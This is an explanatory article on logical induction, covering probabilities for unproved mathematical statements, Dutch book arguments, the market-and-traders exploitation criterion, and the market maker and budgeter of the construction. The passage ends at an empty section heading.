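# Logical induction: forecasts of mathematical statements that no efficient trader can exploit, and how one such forecaster is chosen

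## Uncertainty about mathematical facts, and bets as a test of belief

Logical induction is a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and of revising those probabilities as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set it out in *Logical Induction* (2016) while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They defined a test for sequences of probabilities and found an algorithm that passes it. The test treats each probability as the price of a bet. Roughly, a forecaster passes if no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited money from its prices at limited risk, and a forecaster that passes is called a logical inductor. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run on real problems, as its designers admit. They offer it as a theory of how to reason well about mathematics one has not finished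 working out.

The underlying problem, logical uncertainty, is much older. Suppose nobody has yet run a program that prints the 87,653rd digit of π. A person can understand every line of its code and still have no idea which digit will appear. This differs from ignorance about a coin toss because enough thought would reveal the digit, whereas one has to look at a coin to learn how it fell.

People assign probabilities to mathematical facts they don't know. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of π and expects a reader to give each of the ten candidates a probability of about 1 in 10. The digit isn't random, and nobody has proved that the ten digits turn up equally often in π. Number theorists similarly estimate the chance that a large number N is prime. Before any divisibility tests, 1/ln N is a reasonable figure, or about 1 in 230 for a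 number near 10^100. The standard axioms of probability rule out all of these estimates, even though they look sensible.

### Why the axioms require certainty about theorems

A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with exact rules for which strings of symbols are sentences. A theory is a set of sentences in such a language, taken as axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier sentences by a fixed rule of inference, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. To refute a sentence is to prove its negation. Peano arithmetic, the usual example of a theory, describes the whole numbers with axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction.

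A sentence is undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The sentence that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, provided that the theory proves only truths. By contrast, Peano arithmetic either proves or refutes "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", because a finite calculation settles it and one can turn any finite calculation into a proof.

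The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three axioms for the probabilities of sentences in a formal language: no probability is below 0, every logical truth has probability 1, and if A and B are logically incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a reasoner is also certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and the digit in question is a 7.

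1. If A implies B, then B is equivalent to "A, or else B without A". These two cases exclude each other, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A).
2. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Arithmetic proves B, and therefore also proves "A implies B".
3. Hence P(B) ≥ P(A) = 1.

If the digit is something else, the same argument applied to the negation of B gives P(B) = 0. So P(B) must be either 0 or 1, and cannot be 1/10.

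The axioms do allow uncertainty about undecidable sentences. Yuan cites a theorem, which he attributes to Haim Gaifman, that every probability assignment that obeys the axioms and is certain of a theory corresponds to a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. A theorem of the theory is true in every model, so it gets probability 1. An undecidable sentence is true in some models and false in others, so it can get a probability between 0 and 1. Such a reasoner can be uncertain whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, but not about a digit that can be calculated.

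Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), found it absurd. He wrote that not knowing the first prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Pettigrew, in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020), describes a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to check the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a tautology, true whatever p and q are. The student grows more confident with each completed row of the table, and this does not seem to be a mistake.

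Garber argues that omniscience is not a harmless idealisation like a frictionless plane, because it also spoils the account of ordinary scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Evidence that everyone already accepts has probability 1, and conditioning on it changes nothing, so by the rules the anomaly could not have raised anyone's confidence in the theory. Garber's explanation is that confidence rose because of the discovery that the theory entails the anomaly. An omniscient reasoner could not have made that discovery, because it would already have known every logical fact.

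David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gives an example in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the ring's area but hadn't noticed that the formula matches it. Suppose they had given a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still matching. Then the match had probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and confidence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, about 83%. This update seems exactly right, but every probability in it breaks the axioms, which allow only 0 or 1 for statements that can be proved or disproved, as both the formula and the match can.

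Ray Solomonoff's general theory of prediction has the same gap. In 1964 he described what is now known as the universal semimeasure, a weighted mixture of all computable predictors of bit sequences, in which simpler predictors carry more weight. For each computable predictor, the mixture gives every string of bits at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the predictor gives it. The fraction depends on the predictor but not on the string. If it is 1/1024, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds the predictor's by more than 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. The mixture is called a semimeasure because the probabilities of the two possible next bits can sum to less than one, as some programs in the mixture stop printing. No algorithm can compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as a model of good prediction for a reasoner who is already logically omniscient,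 and they describe their own work as a Solomonoff-style approach for reasoners who are not.

### The Dutch book argument

The main obstacle to dropping the axioms of probability where they are inconvenient is an argument that Frank Ramsey made in a 1926 essay and Bruno de Finetti made in 1937. It starts by treating a probability as a price. A person who gives a sentence probability 0.3 should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that loses the person money however things turn out.

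The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Somebody assigns probability 0.51 to a sentence S and also 0.51 to its negation. A bookie sells this person a $1 ticket on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses two cents whether S is true or not. Ramsey and de Finetti showed more generally that anyone whose prices violate the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book. The bookie needs no inside information, because logical and mathematical skill is enough, as Eells points out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990).

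That last point makes the argument demanding, because only a reasoner who already knows every theorem is safe from every bookie. Suppose a careful person prices each of the ten possible values of the unread digit at 10 cents. The prices add up to exactly $1, so the trick with the two tickets fails. But if the bookie has run the program and seen a 7, the bookie can buy the ticket on 7 for 10 cents and collect $1. The digit is the same in every logically possible world, so the careful person loses 90 cents in all of them, which is a Dutch book by the letter of the definition. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter paper on the same framework, that one theorem known to the bookie but not to the other party is enough.

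### Proposals for a weaker test

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good saw the problem in 1950 and suggested a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would, to comply with the theory, have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published the same year and reprinted as Hacking (2012), avoids this by changing which possibilities count. A sentence is "personally possible" for someone who does not know it to be false. Hacking deliberately used "know" in a sense that lets a person know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for inferring q from these, yet not know q because they have never put the pieces together. A fair bookie must then know no more than the customer, which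 rules out a bookie who has run the program.

Eells thought that this was too lenient. If the customer has not noticed an inconsistency in their own prices, the fair bookie has not noticed it either, so a person counts as rational merely by being unaware of any incoherence. The physicist Matt Leifer took a position close to Hacking's in a comment on *Stuff That's Happened*, the blog post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016) announced the logical induction paper. Leifer considers omniscience a pseudo-problem because an agent has to avoid only those bets that it *believes* are certain to lose. This rule permits bets on the Riemann hypothesis, but it is open to Eells's objection because it does not require anyone to look for such losing bets. Pettigrew, who develops Hacking's idea at length, tries to fix this with a separate account of when a person deserves criticism for failing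 to work something out, which he bases on a theorem of Good's about the value of information. He still requires omniscience of ideal agents with no limits on computation or memory.

Garber keeps the Dutch book argument but applies it to a smaller language. In his "local Bayesianism" a scientist works with a short list of sentences relevant to the problem, and "hypothesis h implies evidence e" is on the list as a single unanalysed sentence. The scientist must give probability 1 to whatever is true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone. To make the new sentences behave like implications, Garber also requires anyone certain of A and of "A implies B" to be certain of B. He then proves that some probability function satisfies these conditions and gives every sentence of the form "A implies B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction. So uncertainty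 about logic is at least consistent with a version of the axioms.

Eells objected to where Garber draws the line between the logical facts a scientist must know and those she may doubt. Garber's scientist must recognise every tautology of the small language, including ones too long for any human to check, yet she may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F", because the small language ignores that sentence's internal structure. A richer language would have the same problem with other sentences. Eells concluded that the line should depend on how complex a logical fact is, and he suggested that rationality might come in degrees according to how much complexity a person can handle. He did not try to define a measure of complexity.

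Garrabrant and colleagues found a usable test by limiting the bookie's computation. They count only the books that an efficient algorithm can find. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that on an input of size n, it takes no more steps than some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. In logical induction, n is the number of the day, so the bookie's computing time can grow from day to day, but only polynomially.

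Suppose that the bet on day n is about digit number 10ⁿ of π. Writing the bet down takes about n symbols, but with every known method the work of finding the digit grows at least roughly in proportion to 10ⁿ. Unless someone discovers a shortcut, no permitted bookie can calculate the digits fast enough to profit from a forecaster who prices each digit at 10 cents. But if the ten digits turn up about equally often at those places, a forecaster who kept pricing the 7 at 30 cents would lose money. A bookie could sell that forecaster the ticket on 7 every day and make about 20 cents a day on average, without calculating anything.

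Even if only efficient bookies are allowed, for any single theorem there is a very fast bookie with that theorem written into its program from the start. One of them has the 87,653rd digit of π and can win its 90 cents without calculating anything. A test that forbade every profit by an efficient bookie would therefore still require omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues forbid only unlimited profit at limited risk, over an endless run of days. This avoids the weakness Eells saw in Hacking, because the bookies do not depend on what the forecaster happens to have noticed. However, the test cannot show whether a forecaster priced a particular sentence well on a particular day, and a forecaster can misprice the 87,653rd digit for a million days and still pass.

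## The market, the traders and the test

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Ten years later, the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still introduces the idea to mathematicians by describing sentences as stocks and a slow deductive process that reveals more theorems. Every term in the definition has a technical meaning, and "exploits" needs the most explanation.

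### Prices

A pricing is a computable function P that gives every sentence a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) from 0 to 1. With S for the set of all sentences and ℚ for the rational numbers, this is

P : S → ℚ ∩ [0, 1]

If P(A) = 0.3, anyone may buy or sell shares of A for 30 cents each. A share of A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. A market is a computable sequence of pricings (P₁, P₂, P₃, …), one for each day. "Computable" means only that some program can work out the price of any sentence on any day, however long that takes. The prices don't have to obey the probability axioms. A market that prices every sentence at 50 cents forever fits this definition, although it forecasts badly.

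The market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct prices only finitely many sentences each day and leaves the rest at 0 for now. They picture a person with an endless spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, who works on column n on day n. The spreadsheet separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more effort. For example, most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

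### Proofs and plausible worlds

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each contained in the next:

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …

Dₙ is the set of sentences proved by day n. In the standard example, it contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. It could also contain the theorems in a public database to which mathematicians submit computer-checked proofs.

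A world W is any assignment of true or false to all sentences, with W(A) = 1 if A is true in W and W(A) = 0 if A is false. A world can be inconsistent, for instance by making both A and "not A" true. A world is plausible on day n if its truth values follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and every sentence in Dₙ is true in it. Garrabrant and colleagues write PC(Dₙ) for the set of these worlds, with PC short for "propositionally consistent".

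Plausibility in this sense is a weak condition, because it takes into account how "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences but ignores the internal structure of sentences like "7 + 5 = 12" or "for every x, x + 0 = x". Until the deductive process proves that 7 + 5 = 12, there can be plausible worlds in which it is false. If nothing proved so far bears on two such sentences, A and B, all four combinations of true and false occur in plausible worlds. If "A or B" enters the deductive process the next day, the combination with both false is ruled out. If the process eventually yields all the theorems of a theory, the worlds that stay plausible on every day are exactly the ones consistent with the theory.

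The list of proofs determines which worlds are plausible, so a forecaster cannot enlarge the set by failing to notice something. Hacking's "personally possible" sentences, by contrast, depend on what a particular person knows. Worlds are infinite objects, but the forecaster doesn't have to survey whole worlds, because a program can check which combinations of truth values for any finite list of sentences agree with Dₙ.

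### Orders and the cash term

Suppose that on day 7 a share of A costs 40 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents. A trader buys three shares of A for $1.20 and sells two shares of B for $0.60, so it pays 60 cents in all. Traders can sell shares they don't own, in which case they owe $1 per share if the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole transaction as

T₇ = −0.60 + 3A − 2B

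The first number is the cash term. To find what the trade is worth in a world, put 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | +$0.40 | +$2.40 |
| A false | −$2.60 | −$0.60 |

Valuing the shares at the market's own prices instead of truth values gives −0.60 + 1.20 − 0.60 = 0. Every trade is worth zero at the prices on the day it is made, because the cash term is always minus the cost of the shares. A trader can therefore profit only when its shares are valued by the truth values in plausible worlds, or when prices change later.

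In general, the number of shares can depend on the prices, so an order is a formula:

Tₙ = c + x₁A₁ + … + xₖAₖ, where c = −x₁Pₙ(A₁) − … − xₖPₙ(Aₖ)

Here x₁ is the number of shares of A₁ that the trader buys, as a function of the prices up to and including day n, and a negative number means a sale. Putting the cash term into the formula gives

Tₙ = x₁(A₁ − Pₙ(A₁)) + … + xₖ(Aₖ − Pₙ(Aₖ))

Each bracket stands for buying one share at the day's price. Tₙ is a trading strategy for day n, and a trader is an infinite sequence of these strategies (T₁, T₂, T₃, …).

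A trader's formulas for the number of shares to order on day n may use only rational numbers and prices from day 1 to day n. The trader can add and multiply these, take the larger of two quantities, and form 1/max(1, x), a version of division that never divides by zero. These operations are enough to express subtraction, the smaller of two quantities and absolute values. For example, a trader can order max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)) shares, where P₆(A) is the price of A on day 6 and P₇(B) is the price of B on day 7. If these prices are 0.5 and 0.2, the trader orders 0.3 shares, and if B costs more than A, it orders none.

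A trader can use such formulas regardless of what the sentences it trades mean. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a strategy that buys the cheaper of A and "not not A" and sells the other, in amounts proportional to the difference in price. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the strategy gains whenever their prices differ.

A trader is efficiently computable if some program prints its formula for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. The formula is a rule for responding to prices, and the program prints it without taking the prices as input. Putting the day's prices into the formula gives the actual trade. The formula can refer to the trader's own past trades, since the program can include the earlier formulas in the new one.

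### Why orders have to be continuous

All the permitted operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. These operations cannot express the rule "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one", because the order jumps from buying one share to selling one when the price reaches 50 cents.

The jumping rule would let a trader profit whatever the market's prices, because arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that computes those prices. For each day n, there is a sentence Xₙ that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, Xₙ is true, and the trader buys it for 40 cents and gains 60. If the price is 50 cents, Xₙ is false, and the trader sells it and keeps the 50 cents. The trader wants to buy or sell at every price, so no price clears the market.

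Whatever the price of Xₙ, the trader gains at least 50 cents and stakes at most 50 cents. Since the market is computable, a finite calculation settles Xₙ, and a deductive process for Peano arithmetic eventually contains the result. The trader could wait for that day before betting on the next sentence of this kind. It would then win at least 50 cents each time, without limit, and never have more than 50 cents at stake. Every market could be exploited this way, so there would be no logical inductors for Peano arithmetic.

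A continuous trader must change its order gradually as the price changes, rather than jump from buying to selling. It might buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one share at any price from 51 cents, and change its order evenly in between, so that it buys half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50. More generally, a continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero at some price in between, where the trader does not trade. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues searches for such prices.

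Their standard ramp is a soft version of the test "is x greater than y?", with a small positive number δ for its width:

- Ind(x > y) = 0 if x is at most y
- Ind(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ
- Ind(x > y) = 1 if x is above y + δ

A trader that wants to sell whenever A costs more than 80 cents can sell Ind(P(A) > 0.8) shares. With δ = 0.01, it sells nothing at 80 cents or below, half a share at 80.5 cents, and a whole share at 81 cents or above. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as meaning that a trader sees prices only to finite precision.

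The remedy is older than logical induction. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) describes a game between a Forecaster and a Sceptic who bets against the forecasts. The Forecaster wins if the Sceptic's capital stays bounded. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives the simplest version. In each round, the Sceptic announces a continuous function S(p), the number of shares to buy at each possible price p. The Forecaster then names a price p, the outcome y turns out to be 0 or 1, and the Sceptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

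The Forecaster can prevent this capital from ever growing. If S is zero at some price, the Forecaster names that price and the capital stays the same. Otherwise, S is positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. If S is positive, the bettor buys at every price, so the Forecaster names the price 1, at which a buyer cannot gain. If S is negative, the bettor sells at every price, so the Forecaster names the price 0, at which a seller cannot gain.

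Vovk and colleagues compare this with a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is then followed by a 1 and every other forecast by a 0, so anyone who separates the forecasts at exactly 0.5 will find them badly biased. But when the Forecaster plays against enough continuous tests at once, the forecasts approach 0.5, and none of those tests can detect the bias.

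In these games the outcome is known at the end of every round, so the bettor's capital is always a single number. Mathematicians may take centuries to settle a sentence, and some sentences can never be settled from the axioms they use. Logical induction therefore needs a separate definition of what a trader's shares are worth before a sentence is settled.

### What counts as exploitation

The sum T₁ + … + Tₙ contains all the cash and shares that a trader has accumulated by day n. In a world W this portfolio has a definite worth, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). The definition collects these values for every day and for every world that is plausible on that day:

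{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W in PC(Dₙ) }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. This means that the trader's losses stay within some fixed limit across all plausible worlds and all days, while its gains have no limit.

Counting only payouts on proved sentences would miss some certain profits, as an example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. None of these shares will ever pay, because neither sentence will ever appear in the deductive process. But once "A or B" appears there, the portfolio is worth at least $10 in every plausible world, a profit of at least $5. The prices were inconsistent with each other, and a trader who could keep buying at them would exploit the market.

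The test would be too strict if it valued each share by whether its sentence is true. For every true sentence of arithmetic, provable or not, some trader buys one share of it every day. This trader could never lose money, and its gains would be unlimited unless the price approached $1 fast enough. To pass the test, a market's prices would therefore have to converge to the truth about every sentence of arithmetic, which no computable sequence of prices can do.

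The number of bets a trader leaves open also matters, because only the proofs found by day n count on day n. Suppose the market prices new theorems at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share of a new theorem Aₙ on each day n, but Aₙ isn't proved until day 2ⁿ. By day 1,024 the trader has spent $512, and ten of its theorems have been proved. If nothing proved so far rules it out, the other 1,014 are all false in some plausible world, where the trader's worth is $10 − $512, or −$502. This figure keeps falling, so the trader doesn't exploit the market even though every share eventually pays.

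A different trader could exploit the same prices by holding only one share at a time. It buys a share, waits for the proof, and then buys a share of the current day's theorem. It gains 50 cents each time and never has more than 50 cents at risk, so its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

### Three traders

The table gives the worth of three traders after n days.

| What the trader does | Worth if the sentence is true | Worth if the sentence is false | Exploits? |
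|---|---|---|---|
| Buys A at $0.30 and "not A" at $0.50 every day | +$0.20 × n | +$0.20 × n | Yes |
| Buys B at $0.50 every day, while B stays undecided for ever | +$0.50 × n | −$0.50 × n | No |
| Buys C once at $0.10 and stops | +$0.90 | −$0.10 | No |

The trader in A spends 80 cents a day on two shares, one in A and one in "not A". Exactly one of these sentences is true in each plausible world, so exactly one of the shares pays $1. After 100 days the trader is $20 ahead in every plausible world, even if nobody has any idea whether A is true. Its worth is never below 20 cents and has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

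Traders have no spending limit, so it isn't enough for the forecaster to gradually narrow the gap between the sum of the two prices and $1. Suppose the two prices on day n added up to $1 less 1/2ⁿ. A trader could then buy 2ⁿ shares of each and still gain a dollar a day. The number 2ⁿ has only n + 1 binary digits, so writing the order takes very little time. A market that prices only the sentences on a daily list, leaving most sentences at 0, can be exploited in a similar way. If a trader can keep finding sentences where both the sentence and its negation are missing from the list, it can buy both for nothing and gain a dollar each time. A logical inductor's list therefore has to grow fast enough to prevent this.

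The trader in B has paid $50 by day 100 and holds 100 shares. It is $50 ahead in plausible worlds where B is true and $50 behind in the others. Both figures grow without limit, and because the possible loss is unlimited, this trader does not exploit the market. Without the condition on losses, no market could pass the test. Suppose a second trader sells one share of B every day. For each day's trades, the buyer's gain if B is true and the seller's gain if B is false add up to $1, whatever the price. At least one of the two traders therefore has unlimited possible gains, however sensibly the forecaster prices B.

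If a proof of B does arrive, the outcome depends on what happens to the price. Suppose B enters the deductive process on day 1,001. The trader's worst position was −$500, on day 1,000. On day 1,001, B becomes true in every plausible world and the trader is $500.50 ahead. If the price stays at 50 cents, the gain rises by 50 cents a day forever and the trader exploits the market, so the forecaster can be late in raising the price but has to raise it eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues use "1 + 1 = 2" as their example of a theorem stuck at 50 cents.

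A trader can sometimes exploit the market without a proof, because its gains have to be unlimited only in some plausible worlds. If the price of an undecided sentence fell so quickly that a trader could buy an unlimited number of shares for a dollar in total, that trader would exploit the market even if nobody ever proved the sentence.

The trader in C could be the bookie with the 87,653rd digit of π written into its program. It stops after one bet, so its worth never exceeds 90 cents. If it bought a billion shares, it would gain $900 million, and the criterion would allow this because the gain is still a fixed amount. The criterion also allows an endless series of profits with a finite total, such as 90 cents, then 45 cents, then 22.5 cents and so on, which never add up to more than $1.80.

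### What could have been defined differently

Limiting traders to polynomial time is a convention, and Garrabrant and colleagues remark in their shorter 2017 paper that it is not crucial to the definition. If traders had only about n² steps on day n, the market would face fewer traders, and the resulting logical inductors would be "dumber", in the 2016 paper's word, but would take less time to run. Polynomial time is convenient because many constructions stay within it. For instance, if a program can list a sequence of sentences in polynomial time, it can also list every second sentence, or the sentences numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

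The traders' computing time must also be limited, because requiring continuity is not enough. Suppose a trader has enough time to run the market's own program. On day n it can calculate the price of Xₙ, the sentence about its own price, and then place a fixed order to buy one share if that price is below 50 cents or sell one share otherwise. This order is continuous because it is a constant, 1 or −1, that doesn't depend on prices. If the trader waits for each sentence to appear in the deductive process, it wins at least 50 cents each time, just like the discontinuous trader. A logical inductor therefore needs more computing time than any single trader it guards against, and no market whose prices can be computed in polynomial time is a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

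Garrabrant and colleagues also call their list of permitted operations "somewhat arbitrary". They need orders that are continuous, that a program can write down in polynomial time, and that are varied enough to pick out many kinds of mistake in the prices. Formulas made of straight-line pieces, or a broader class of functions, could be used instead. A trader's order could also be a range of trades at certain prices. At exactly 50 cents, a trader could then accept anything between buying one share and selling one, which would fill in the jump between buying and selling. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest hiding the prices from the traders. Each trader would instead see random answers of "true" or "false", drawn with the market's probabilities, and the test would be whether the market almost surely avoids exploitation.

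The deductive process can also be chosen. It can list the theorems of arithmetic or of set theory, but its sentences don't have to be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the pixels of a webcam image as a possible subject. A market passes or fails the test only relative to a particular process. If the process contradicts itself, the test becomes worthless, because every market then counts as a logical inductor. From the day of the contradiction there are no plausible worlds, so the set of a trader's possible worths gains no new members. The set contains only finitely many numbers from the earlier days, so it has an upper bound and the trader doesn't exploit the market. The theorems about what logical inductors learn therefore assume a consistent theory.

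## How a logical inductor is computed

The criterion would be of little use if no computable market met it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process at least one market does, and their proof consists of an algorithm that computes its prices. Each day the algorithm merges the orders of many traders into one combined order. It then looks for prices at which this combined order can gain next to nothing. It has three parts:

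| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | An order for today, as a formula in today's prices, and all earlier prices | Today's prices |
| Budgeter | One trader's orders so far, a budget, all earlier prices and the sentences proved so far | The trader's order for today, scaled down where necessary |
| Trading firm | All earlier prices and the sentences proved so far | One combined order for today |

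### The market maker

On day n the market maker finds prices at which a given trader's order is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. For a single sentence, Vovk and colleagues' argument from defensive forecasting shows that such a price exists. With several sentences, the order for A can depend on the price of B and the order for B on the price of A, so the market maker has to find the prices together.

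Garrabrant and colleagues do this with a rule for adjusting a whole table of prices at once. Let V be a trial table for the sentences in the order, and let x(A) be the number of shares of A that the trader would buy at those prices. The rule replaces each price V(A) with

max(0, min(1, V(A) + x(A)))

The adjustment adds to the price of A the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the price between 0 and 1. Adding shares to a price is odd, as the paper acknowledges, but only the direction of the change matters.

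For two sentences, the possible tables of prices form a square, and for k sentences they form a k-dimensional cube. The rule sends each point of the cube to a point of the same cube, and it is continuous because the trader's orders are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous map from a cube to itself sends at least one point to itself. If the trader buys A at the prices given by that point, the price of A must already be 1, since otherwise the rule would have raised it. Similarly, if the trader sells A, the price must already be 0. Nobody can gain by buying a share for $1 or selling one for $0, so the whole trade is worth at most zero in every world.

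Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to find the fixed point, and repeating the rule can fail. With one sentence and an order of 3(0.5 − p) shares at price p, the fixed point is 0.5. But starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.7, then 0.1, then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The fixed point can also be irrational, as with an order of 1 − 2p² shares, which is zero only at 1/√2, while market prices must be rational.

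The market maker therefore searches by brute force. It goes through a fixed sequence of all finite tables of rational prices. For each table, it computes the trade and what that trade would be worth under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. It stops at the first table for which the trade is never worth more than 2⁻ⁿ. The search always ends, because rational prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test. Sentences that don't appear in the order get a price of 0 for the day.

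The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so a trader who faces the market maker every day is always less than $1 ahead, in any world on any day. This holds whatever the deductive process contains, because the market maker doesn't use it. Any consistency in the final prices therefore has to come from the traders. If a trader ignores the link between A and "not A", for example, the market maker might price both at 90 cents.

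### An illustration with one sentence and two traders

Suppose that only one sentence is for sale, at price p, and that there are two traders. The first orders 0.8 − p shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.3 − p shares. Budgets play no part in this illustration, and the combined order gives the first trader weight 1/2 and the second weight 1/4:

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.475 − 0.75p

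This is zero at p = 0.475/0.75 = 19/30, or about 0.633. At that price the first trader wants to buy a sixth of a share and the second wants to sell a third of a share. Weighting reduces each order to a twelfth of a share, so the two cancel. The price is the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.3, so it depends on the weights.

The actual market maker would not find 19/30 straight away. Suppose the two traders repeat their orders every day and the search tries fractions in order of increasing denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on.

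| Day | Gain allowed | First price that passes | Combined order at that price | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0 | 0.475 | $0.475 |
| 2 to 4 | $0.25, falling to $0.0625 | 1/2 | 0.1 | $0.05 |
| 5 | $0.0313 | 2/3 | −0.025 | $0.0167 |
| 6 | $0.0156 | 3/5 | 0.025 | $0.01 |
| 7 | $0.0078 | 5/8 | 0.00625 | $0.0023 |

The search reaches 19/30 on day 12 and stays there. The price of 0 on day 1 passes only because the first day's allowance is so large.

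The condition in the 2016 paper limits the value of the whole trade, so a small enough order can go through at a middling price. In the table, for example, the two traders together buy a tenth of a share at 50 cents on day 4. The short summary of the proof in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) is therefore wrong to state that on day n the trader buys only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and sells only at prices below 2⁻ⁿ.

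### The budgeter

A market maker that can keep one trader from exploiting it can do the same with many, if the algorithm first combines them into a single trader. The algorithm can't just add up their orders, because one trader's losses can outweigh another's profits. If one trader gains 20 cents a day without risk and another loses $1 a day, their sum loses 80 cents a day, so it doesn't exploit the market, even though the first trader does.

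The budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, and works as follows on day n:

1. If the trader's own orders would have left it b dollars or more behind on some earlier day, in some world that was plausible on that day, the budgeter replaces today's order with zero.
2. Otherwise, for each world plausible today, it compares what today's order would lose there with the money the trader has left there, which is b plus the trader's gains or minus its losses so far.
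3. If the order would lose more than the trader has left in some of these worlds, the budgeter scales the whole order down until the trader can afford it in all of them.

In symbols, it multiplies the order Tₙ by the smallest value, over all worlds W that are plausible on day n, of

1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁)))

Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader is $3 behind in one plausible world, leaving it $2 there. If today's order would lose $4 in that world, the budgeter halves the order, so the trader ends the day $5 behind there instead of $7. From the next day on, rule 1 applies and this version of the trader never trades again, even if a proof later rules out that world. The same trader with a budget of $8 keeps trading.

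A trader can risk its winnings as well as its budget. For example, a trader with a budget of $1 that is $9 ahead in every plausible world can risk $10 on its next order. Successful traders can therefore place larger orders over time, while bad ones drop out. The market learns from experience in this way, although the traders' weights stay fixed.

The budgeter must scale each order before the market maker sets today's prices, but the order's possible loss depends on those prices. The scaling factor is therefore a formula in today's prices. This formula uses only the operations that traders may use, so the scaled order is still continuous and the market maker can handle it.

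Only the budgeter part of the algorithm uses the deductive process, though a trader's own program may also search for proofs. The budgeter doesn't use the meanings of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine numbering the basic sentences of arithmetic, so that the algorithm receives only statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true".

The proof of the criterion uses three properties of the budgeter:

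- If a trader never falls b dollars behind in a plausible world, its orders stay exactly as they were.
- A trader with budget b never falls more than b dollars behind in a plausible world.
- If a trader exploits the market, it still does so under some budget.

The third property follows from the first. By definition, a trader who exploits the market has a limit on its losses, so a budget of any whole number of dollars above that limit never restricts its trades.

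### The trading firm

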